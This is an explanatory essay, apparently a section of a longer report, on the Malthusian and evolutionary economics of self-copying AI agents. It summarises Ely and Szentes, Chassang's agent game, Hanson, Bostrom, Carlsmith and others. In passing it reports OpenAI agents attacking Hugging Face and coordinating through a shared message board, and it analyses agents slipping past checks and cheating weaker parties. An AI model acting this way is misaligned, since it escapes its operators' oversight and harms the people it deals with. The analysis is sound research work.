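The machine that makes 1.01 copies fails the check only when the error is close to its maximum. If larger errors are steadily less likely, with the probability falling to zero at the maximum, the machine fails 0.5 per cent of the time. Its growth is 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, so it spreads. A machine that makes 1.05 copies fails 12.5 per cent of the time, and its growth is only 1.05 × 0.875, or about 0.92.

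Small errors succeed because halving the excess halves the gain but cuts the risk of detection to a quarter. However accurate the estimate, a small enough excess gains more than it risks. Ely and Szentes prove that the efficient economy is therefore never stable without perfect transparency. In the only stable outcome, machines make only machines, people consume nothing, and the electricity is spread so thinly that each machine can only just replace itself.

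The theorem describes where the economy can settle, but not how fast it gets there. In this example, with buyers this strict, the fastest-spreading type takes about 140 generations to double relative to normal machines. If the estimate were ten times as accurate, doubling would take about 14,000 generations. That is about 14,000 years for factories that replace themselves every year, too slow to threaten anyone alive today, but only about 19 months for software that copies itself every hour.

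The result also holds only if machines pass on software that people can't replace. If a factory could wipe each new machine and install tested software, the error would last one generation. Operators can do this with today's models by reloading the original.

The other assumptions matter less, but some are fragile. Buyers judge each machine by a single reading. If they averaged a thousand readings from the same family line, an excess of 0.01 would be obvious, and only much smaller and slower errors would escape. Also, if all measurement errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, the 1.01 machine would fail the check 5 per cent of the time, and strict buyers would eliminate it. Finally, every firm is too small to affect the economy, so none has a reason to protect it, but a large owner of machines would have one.

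In Pinter's economy, falling wages restrain agents whose objectives never change, but in Ely and Szentes's model the mix of machines changes, and prices can't stop that change. Ely and Szentes had announced the result by October 2023, and economists were still citing the January 2024 version in October 2026.

### Agents that refuse to trade with selfish agents

Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, removes all human control and asks whether agents could keep one another in line. In the paper's game, half the agents grow barley and half grow hops, so they have to trade in pairs to make beer. Each agent then sends some of its beer to people and invests the rest in expansion. Farms regularly die, and the agents that have invested most are the most likely to take over the vacant land.

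An agent that gives away half its beer has half as much to invest, so generous agents would dwindle if trade didn't protect them. Before agreeing to trade, each agent can read its partner's constitution, a short list of written principles.

Suppose every agent shares its beer and refuses to trade with any agent that doesn't. This arrangement is unstable because an agent that shares but trades with anyone faces no penalty. Agents that don't check their partners can therefore accumulate, and selfish agents can then spread. Adding a rule against trading with agents that don't check creates the same problem again, since nobody enforces the new rule.

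Chassang proves that a rule which refers to itself closes the gap: refuse any partner whose principles are weaker than your own, including this one. If agents with this rule send a share s of their beer to people and selfish agents make up a share u of the population, the rule's followers grow faster as long as

(1 − s)(1 − u) > u

The left side is what a follower invests, multiplied by its chance of meeting another follower. The right side is a selfish agent's chance of meeting another selfish agent, the only kind that will trade with it. When s is one half, the followers win as long as selfish agents make up less than a third of the population.

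Above a third, the advantage reverses, and the followers can't recover until they are two thirds of the population again. If principles keep changing at random, the population eventually crosses that threshold, and crossing back is much less likely. Even if changes in both directions were equally common, by Chassang's formula a population of ten agents would spend only about 0.2 per cent of its time in the generous state in the long run, and larger populations would spend even less.

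Chassang's remedy is a pragmatic version of the rule. Its followers share and enforce when they are a large majority but act like selfish agents when they are few, so they lose nothing by being outnumbered. If the thresholds meet certain conditions and changes are rare, a population of only these agents and selfish ones spends at least half its time in the generous state.

To test the rules on real AI agents, Chassang had OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna make every decision on 100 farms for 100 rounds, with ten runs for each starting constitution. All the constitutions told agents to give people at least half their beer, but the pragmatic one lowered this to 30 per cent when a partner didn't share, and relaxed the trading rules whenever the average share going to people fell below 40 per cent.

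| Starting rule on trade | Share of beer sent to people | Beer sent to people | Total beer | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade with anyone | 14% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Refuse agents that don't share | 22% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Also refuse agents without this kind of rule | 27% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic version | 33% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Stricter rules kept agents generous for longer, but they also blocked trades that would have produced beer, so the self-referring rule gave people hardly any more beer than the simpler one. The pragmatic version did best, though its lead was only borderline statistically significant. No rule stopped the share going to people from falling. By the last 20 rounds it was down to about 6 per cent under the first three rules and still declining under the pragmatic version.

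Selection wasn't the only cause of the decline. Each round, the simulation rewrote one of up to ten principles at about a quarter of the farms, guided only by the latest results. If each of the ten slots for principles was equally likely to change, the original sharing rule would survive 100 rounds in only about 8 per cent of family lines, even if generosity didn't hurt a farm's results. Chassang chose high rates of change to keep the simulation affordable, so the comparison between rules is more informative than the speed of the decline.

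Chassang's solution works only if agents can verify one another's principles. This is much harder than reading them, because a published constitution doesn't prove that an agent follows it. The agents also have to need one another. If one company's agents could grow both barley and hops, a boycott wouldn't hurt them.

### How far today's agents meet the conditions

A few developers train the models behind most agents, so selection has little to act on except differences in operators' instructions and fine-tuning. When a developer alters its model, many agents' values can also change at once without any selection among them. Open-weight models allow more variation, and their developers have less control because they can't recall the models.

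The link between earning and reproducing is even weaker. In the farming game, an agent that keeps more beer gets more farms, but when Fin resolves a complaint, Salesforce gets the money and decides whether to run more copies of Fin, retrain it or pay its shareholders. If Salesforce rewards profitable behaviour every time, the result may look much like natural selection, but it depends on decisions that the firm can change.

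Agents can also pass on behaviour without copying their models. Chassang points out that official reports on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face don't describe agents making full copies of themselves. But the agents spread methods and goals through their message board. A later agent read an earlier one's mistaken account of how the task was scored, accepted it and then organised hundreds of others. This requires only a shared place to write, which many operators give their agents on purpose. An operator that knows where the notes are can erase them.

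An agent would be much closer to the machines in Ely and Szentes's economy if it paid for its own computing, kept the remaining income and could start new copies of itself. GPT-6 Sol earned far more than its model fees in Andon Labs' vending simulation, so the price of computing may not be the main obstacle. But the real businesses that Andon Labs' agents were running in December 2026 had lost money as a group, so together they could not have paid for their own computing.

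## The Malthusian model and where AI agents depart from it

An AI agent that paid for its own computing and spent the rest of its income on starting copies of itself would be in much the same position as the poor in Thomas Robert Malthus's account. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), a post on a history blog, traces the idea of a Malthusian trap to Malthus's *An Essay on the Principle of Population*, published in 1798. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sums up the argument that when workers earn more, more of their children survive, and the extra workers drive wages back down.

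### Better ploughs and more people

Suppose a valley has a fixed amount of farmland. As more people farm it, each of them harvests less. Let income per head fall with the square root of the population:

income per head = A / √population

A measures how good the farming methods are. If A is 1,000 sacks of grain a year, 10,000 people harvest 10 sacks each. If 10 sacks is subsistence, the income at which births equal deaths, the population stays at 10,000.

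A better plough raises A to 1,500 and income to 15 sacks per person. More children survive, so the population grows, and each extra person lowers income per head. Growth stops when income is back at 10 sacks, by which time the valley's population has more than doubled to 22,500.

Income falls back to subsistence slowly. If the population grows by 0.2 per cent a year for every sack above subsistence, half the gain is gone after 51 years, and income is still half a sack above subsistence after 195 years. If farming methods improve by 1 per cent every year instead of once, income settles at 20 sacks, because the population then grows by 2 per cent a year, which is just enough to cancel the improvement. People can therefore live well above subsistence for as long as technology improves fast enough to offset population growth.

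Since Malthus wrote, the economy has generally grown faster than the population. Bostrom (2009) notes that the world economy had grown by about 3 per cent a year over three decades while population growth had slowed to just over 1 per cent, and that fertility has fallen sharply in rich countries. Human population growth is limited because parents choose to have fewer children than they could support and a child takes about fifteen years to mature, but neither limit applies to software.

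### Workers that copy in minutes

The economist Robin Hanson applied the model to copied human minds. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if people learned to copy their brains into computers before anyone built human-level AI. He predicted that the copies would multiply quickly and that wages would fall, although total wealth should rise. In *The Age of Em*, the book Dafoe cited, he calls the copies ems, short for emulations. In his scenario, most ems work nearly all the time for wages near subsistence, and most are temporary copies deleted after a short task.

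Hanson told Gizmodo that when computers are easy to make, an em's wage falls to the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus the cost of training for the job divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever premium it takes to get a second em to compete for that kind of work. Suppose hardware costs $1 an hour, training costs $10 million, and each copy works 5,000 hours. Training then adds 20 cents an hour if there are 10,000 copies and 0.2 cents if there are a million.

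The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib, calls the Malthusian model a "colossal failure" for biological humans but thinks it suits minds that people can copy like software. AI agents are software, so his reasoning seems to apply to them.

| In the valley | In an agent business |
|---|---|
| People | Running copies of an agent |
| Farmland | Compute, and customers' demand for the work |
| Income per head | Earnings per copy |
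| Subsistence | Running cost per copy |
| Births and deaths | Operators starting and stopping copies |

Suppose 10,000 copies of an agent each bring in $4 an hour and cost $1 an hour to run, and earnings per copy fall with the square root of the number of copies, as harvests did. Operators make $3 an hour on each copy, so they start more. They stop at 160,000 copies, when each brings in only the $1 an hour it costs to run. If cheaper chips then halve the running cost, the number of copies rises to 640,000, each earns 50 cents an hour, and the operators' margin is back to zero. Customers get far more work done at a much lower price.

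The speed of copying makes the biggest difference. If the valley's population responded to spare grain a thousand times as fast, half the gain from the plough would be gone in 19 days. Steady progress of 1 per cent a year wouldn't help much either, because it would keep income at 10.01 sacks instead of 20. Real operators adjust more slowly than this, since finding customers for a new copy takes longer than starting one.

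Bostrom concludes that if a government guaranteed every upload an income and let uploads copy themselves freely, it would go bankrupt however fast the economy grew. A single upload that doubled every day would have more than a billion descendants in a month.

### What subsistence might do to values

*Meditations on Moloch*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the best-known account of how Malthusian competition could erode values. In a passage that *Quote explainer* reproduces, a few rats reach an empty island full of food and spend their spare time making art. Within a few generations the island has ten thousand rats, as many as it can feed, and some of each new generation starve. One sect gives up art to look for food and loses slightly fewer members than the others. Eventually no rat makes art, and any sect that revives it dies out.

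Alexander's general claim, reproduced in *Book Notes*, is that competitors who sacrifice some other value to gain an advantage will prosper, and those who refuse will disappear. Once everyone has made the sacrifice, nobody is ahead and all are worse off than before. He calls whatever drives this process Moloch.

Bostrom describes two ways competition could eliminate things we value among uploads. In one, uploads hire specialised software for arithmetic, then for language, then for personal decisions, because doing these things themselves is less efficient. The result could be a rich and complicated society with nobody conscious in it. In the other, workers stay conscious but drop humour, love and play, because endless repetitive work earns more. Bostrom offers these scenarios only to undermine the assumption that evolution leads somewhere good, and doesn't predict either one.

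He also considers the hopeful possibility that art and play might survive as proof of ability, much as a peacock's extravagant tail proves its health because only a healthy bird can support one. But an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would provide the same proof with fewer resources.

Caplan thinks Hanson's ems would lose their human traits when employers choose whom to copy. Hanson often predicts that ems will do what people typically do, but he also says that only a tiny, hand-picked group of people will be copied. On Econlib (2016), Caplan asked why employers wouldn't pick "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". If he is right, the ems' values would narrow before any copy is poor. AI agents are more like Caplan's ems than like the rats, because a developer shapes an agent's behaviour in training, before any copy earns anything.

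Alexander himself named four things that hold the process back, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, lists:

- There may be more resources than competitors can yet use.
- Cruelty may be physically inefficient, as when badly treated workers produce less.
- Competitors may be competing to provide things that people want.
- People may coordinate.

Alexander thought only coordination could lastingly protect values from competition. Mowshowitz replies that sacrificing values to compete is usually not even slightly efficient, and that most people in Malthusian conditions still had lives outside work. *Perfect Competition*, the next essay in his series, argues that perfect competition would destroy all value, so competition must be imperfect because value remains.

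The reply works well for the past, but Mowshowitz concedes that it wouldn't hold against artificial general intelligence. The outcome for AI agents depends on which of the imperfections would remain when agents can be copied cheaply.

### Who collects the difference

The valley's farmland was fixed, but chip makers produce more compute every year. This growth mainly changes who gets the money, rather than providing an escape from the Malthusian trap.

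In the earlier example, 160,000 copies could run at a cost of $1 an hour each. Suppose there are only enough processors for 40,000. Each copy then brings in $2 an hour, so any operator with a spare processor could make a profit of $1 an hour by running another copy. Operators bid against one another for processors until running a copy costs $2 an hour, which again leaves them with no profit.

The extra dollar goes to whoever owns the processors. Economists call this a rent, meaning income above what it takes to keep something in supply. Here the compute rent is $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. The premium that Anthropic paid for short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026 was partly this kind of rent.

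Subsistence works differently for AI agents than for the people in Malthus's model. A person needs roughly the same amount of food whatever grain costs, so biology sets the subsistence level. For a copy of an AI agent, that level is its running cost, a price that rises to meet the copy's earnings when compute is scarce and falls when compute is plentiful. A copy that earns only enough to cover its running cost may therefore be doing very valuable work.

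If chip makers doubled the supply to 80,000 processors, each copy would earn $1.41 and the rent would fall to about $33,000 an hour. At 160,000 processors the rent would disappear, and customers would benefit from lower prices. Farmland can earn rent for centuries because nobody can make more land, but compute rent lasts only as long as the shortage. Inputs to compute, such as electricity or suitable sites, could still be permanently scarce. Bostrom points out that even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light would gain resources more slowly than a freely copying population could grow.

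The example also shows how agents at subsistence can coexist with rich owners. Every copy earns just enough to cover its costs, while the owners of 40,000 processors share $350 million a year. Econlib describes a conversation in which Caplan and Hanson reached nearly the same view of the distant future, in which intelligent machines vastly outnumber people and earn only their subsistence, while people continue to consume far more than they need to survive. Wages for human work would also fall to subsistence, so people would need other income, such as from property, and those who owned nothing would not have that protection.

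The processor owners collect the slack as rent. They could spend 5 cents per copy-hour on safeguards and still keep 95 per cent of that rent. The operators that hire the processors decide how the agents behave but have no surplus to pay for safeguards. A processor owner could require safeguards in its contracts, but it would risk losing customers to owners that didn't.

Unlike a farmer or an em, an AI agent also has no income of its own. A farmer with spare food can feed another child, but an agent's earnings belong to its operator, as Fin's do to Salesforce. This large difference depends on property law and on firms keeping control of their agents' accounts. A law that let agents own property would remove much of the difference.

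### Idle copies, specialists and permits

A farmer who earns nothing for a year starves, but an operator can switch off an agent that earns nothing and store it. A model with 671 billion parameters, the size of one of DeepSeek's, takes up about 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Storing it costs about $13 a month at 2 cents per gigabyte, and the operator can start any number of copies from that one file.

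Storing models will stay cheap regardless of the law, and cheap storage makes selection reversible. On Alexander's island, rats that want to revive art have to compete from the start with rats that make none. An operator that regrets switching to a careless model can reload the careful one the same afternoon, provided the file still exists and suitable hardware can run it. But a stored model serves no customers, so storage preserves its values without giving them any influence.

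Customers want many kinds of work from AI agents, while the valley grew only one crop. An agent that handles a hospital's billing doesn't compete directly with one that books freight. Hanson's formula allows for this, since training costs and the premium for a second competitor both differ from job to job. In a small specialised market, earnings can stay above running cost for years because a rival wouldn't earn enough to justify the investment.

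In a December 2025 talk, AI researcher Beren Millidge pointed to plankton as evidence that variety survives Malthusian competition. Plankton compete fiercely for sunlight in a largely uniform ocean, yet no single species has replaced the rest. One reason is that when a species becomes very successful, others gain by specialising against it, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. Another is that a fixed energy budget stops any organism from being good at everything.

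This should hold for agents too, since computing used for one ability isn't available for another. But a varied market can still leave every kind of agent with thin margins, just as every species of plankton in a varied ocean can be close to starvation. Cheaper training would also make specialised markets easier to enter.

Governments can limit entry directly. If a regulator issued permits for only 20,000 copies in the earlier example, each copy would earn $2.83 an hour and cost $1 an hour to run. The permit holders would keep the difference, or the government could auction the permits and collect about $37,000 an hour. Permits could also carry conditions, such as keeping safeguards switched on.

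Such protection lasts only as long as the institution behind it, and places with different rules compete. Hanson accepts that minimum-wage laws could raise ems' pay but warns that they could disadvantage the places that pass them. Bostrom would prefer to tax the most ruthlessly efficient ways of life and subsidise the valuable ones rather than ban anything, because a tax leaves the efficient methods in use where they help most. But he thinks the same problem reappears between countries, because one that taxes growth to protect what it values will fall behind one that doesn't.

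Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control the process indefinitely. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code that enforces itself. He admits that it might also become oppressive and permanent.

Rules for agent operators could probably work without worldwide agreement. A country can apply its rules to every agent sold to its own customers, wherever the operator is based, so foreign operators don't automatically gain by being careless. The country's exporters would still face rivals abroad that don't follow the rules.

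### Copying the winner's strategy

Owners who live far above subsistence can pay for costly values, but they can still lose share to owners who reinvest more. Suppose two owners each hold half the world's wealth and earn 5 per cent a year. One reinvests everything, while the other gives 1 per cent of its wealth each year to causes it cares about. After a century the generous owner is nearly 50 times richer, but its share of the world's wealth has fallen from 50 to 27 per cent. After 500 years its share is below 1 per cent.

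Bostrom distinguishes between a type of agent dying out and surviving with a shrinking share of everything. He considers even the second a disaster, because the winners would use up resources that could have supported better lives. That judgement depends on caring about the very long run. Someone who mainly wanted a secure life for existing people might be content with 1 per cent of an enormous economy.

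The generous owner can keep its share from falling if it also reinvests everything for 500 years and gives the money away afterwards. The AI researcher Paul Christiano stated the general idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). For any strategy an AI with bad aims could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use an equivalent one and gain about as much. People who start with 99 per cent of the resources should therefore end up with about 99 per cent of the influence. The name comes from game theory, where some proofs let one player borrow the other's strategy.

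The researcher Wei Dai raised several objections in the comments. People could keep their share of influence but waste it, and so not get what they want. They also make mistakes that an ideal strategist wouldn't, and they can't copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand.

Christiano answered that people wouldn't have to choose the strategy themselves, because they could ask their own AI to gain influence for them to use later. If that AI were as capable as its rivals, it could identify the resources that matter as well as they could. He agreed that people might hand their resources to an AI that only seemed like a good idea. He also accepted that people who care less about the distant future will have less influence over it, but thought this would give rival AIs only a one-time advantage. Dai replied that a one-time advantage could still mean losing much of the future's value.

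The assumption works best for values about how to use profits. An operator that wants to give its profits to charity can copy a rival's prices, marketing and software, and differ only in where the money goes. But one that refuses to let its agents lie can't copy a rival's strategy of winning customers by lying.

### Values that want only to grow

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith built on this problem in *Can Goodness Compete?*, a talk he gave in July 2025. He set aside whether people can compete with AI as workers, since he is sure they eventually can't. Human values could in principle still direct AI labour, just as a parent's values direct the work of a security guard they hire. He also assumed that engineers can make AI systems pursue whatever aims people give them, and asked whether good values would still be at a disadvantage.

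Carlsmith thinks Alexander's essay blurs two problems. One of Alexander's examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms that can each earn $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, and a filter that removes the waste costs $300 a month. If everyone uses a filter, each farm earns $700. A farm that switches its filter off saves $300 and loses only $1 from its own waste, so owners stop using filters and profits fall to zero. Every owner would be better off under an enforced rule requiring filters, and all of them could agree to one.

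Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* suggests that being slightly less selfish, perhaps 95 per cent instead of 100, is enough to escape such traps. If that means an owner counts $1 of other farms' losses as 5 cents of its own, it isn't enough on this lake. One farm's waste costs the other 999 farms a total of $999 a month. Its owner would count that as about $50, far less than the $299 it gains by polluting. To stop polluting, it would need to count each dollar of their losses as about 30 cents. A few owners willing to punish polluters might do more to reduce pollution than a slight drop in everyone's selfishness.

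Carlsmith's harder problem arises when one side has no interest in an agreement. He imagines "locusts", agents that value growth and consumption for their own sake. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. An AI that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips would need the galaxy's material, so it would have a reason to agree to a slower race. Good agents can't copy the locusts without destroying what they hoped to use, and the locusts won't agree to stop. If both start from the same place, the faster one reaches everywhere else first, so even a 1 per cent advantage could matter enormously.

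He also lists more ordinary disadvantages. Good agents may refuse to lie or steal, or may have frail humans to protect. They may stop to think about whether a plan causes suffering while a rival goes ahead. An operator whose safeguards protect only outsiders faces similar disadvantages.

Carlsmith uses the locusts partly as a device for argument. He acknowledges that he can choose whichever rival would most damage good values, and that real competition might never produce such a rival. One reader put the chance that defence beats attack in space at perhaps 80 per cent, and commented that ignoring the locusts altogether would therefore lose about 20 per cent of the future's value. Carlsmith is surprised that anyone feels confident about how wars between galaxies would turn out.

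He also doubts that a locust world would be entirely worthless. Locusts would have to be very intelligent to build spaceships, and they would be conscious if every sufficiently intelligent mind is. He is less hopeful about kindness to the weak, because it does little to help a competitor.

An audience member suggested that markets reward good behaviour because firms compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets respond to preferences weighted by money, so a market of unconscious agents trading staples for paperclips could work perfectly and contain nothing he values. The audience member's argument is stronger for today's agent operators, because their customers are still businesses run by people. It would weaken as agents bought more from other agents.

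Carlsmith tentatively concludes that the best futures would require preventing some kinds of competition, perhaps by forbidding anyone to create locust-like agents. He finds this frightening because a power strong enough to stop every dangerous newcomer could also become tyrannical or stagnant, and its supporters might never get the kind of control they had in mind.

### Competition as a source of values

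Millidge disputes the premise that values are a luxury. He argues that people evolved under Malthusian competition, which gave them friendship, curiosity and anger at cheats. A group that cooperates can beat individuals who fight one another, so competition favours creatures that help their friends and punish traitors. Ideals such as honour and justice spread the same habits through whole societies. AI agents that had to live with one another might develop something similar.

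Millidge thinks that removing competition doesn't protect values, because creatures under no pressure drift at random, usually towards something worse. Alexander's later essay *Studies On Slack* (Slate Star Codex, 2020) argues that a species improves fastest somewhere between total competition and none. These views may conflict less than they seem to, since slack can preserve a costly value without creating one.

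Millidge's history has a gap that Bostrom pointed out in such arguments two decades earlier, when he warned against treating past progress as a guide to the future. If competition produced creatures that care about kindness on only one planet in a thousand, everyone who wonders about the origin of kindness would still live on one of those planets. Human existence therefore shows that competition can produce such values, but is little evidence of how often it does.

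According to Millidge, cooperation requires agents that have roughly equal power, gain from dealing with one another, communicate well and remember who cheated. They must also be unable to calculate every consequence, so that they rely on simple rules such as "don't steal". AI agents may meet some of these conditions better than people do, because they could exchange information faster, remember for longer and perhaps read one another's thoughts.

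AI agents might not meet some of the conditions under which competition preserves cooperative values. An agent with enough computing power could work out exactly when betraying others would benefit it, so it would need no general rule against betrayal. Agents might merge instead of trading. If they could monitor one another perfectly, they would cooperate without needing trust, and values that exist to prevent cheating might disappear.

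Unequal power matters most for people. Suppose two traders each earn $3 from every honest deal. If one cheats, it earns $5 once, but the other stops trusting it and both earn $1 from every later deal. By the standard theory of repeated games, honesty pays if the chance of another deal is always at least 50 per cent. Now suppose the cheater is so powerful that it can still take $3 from every later deal, whatever the victim does. Cheating then pays however long the relationship lasts. Powerful AI agents could cooperate closely with one another and still cheat people.

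For a world of many AI systems, Millidge recommends giving as many of them as possible broadly humane aims, even if those aims differ in detail, so that they have a reason to band together against systems without such aims. Chassang's farming game gives this some support, because boycotts of selfish agents worked there only while those agents were a small enough minority.
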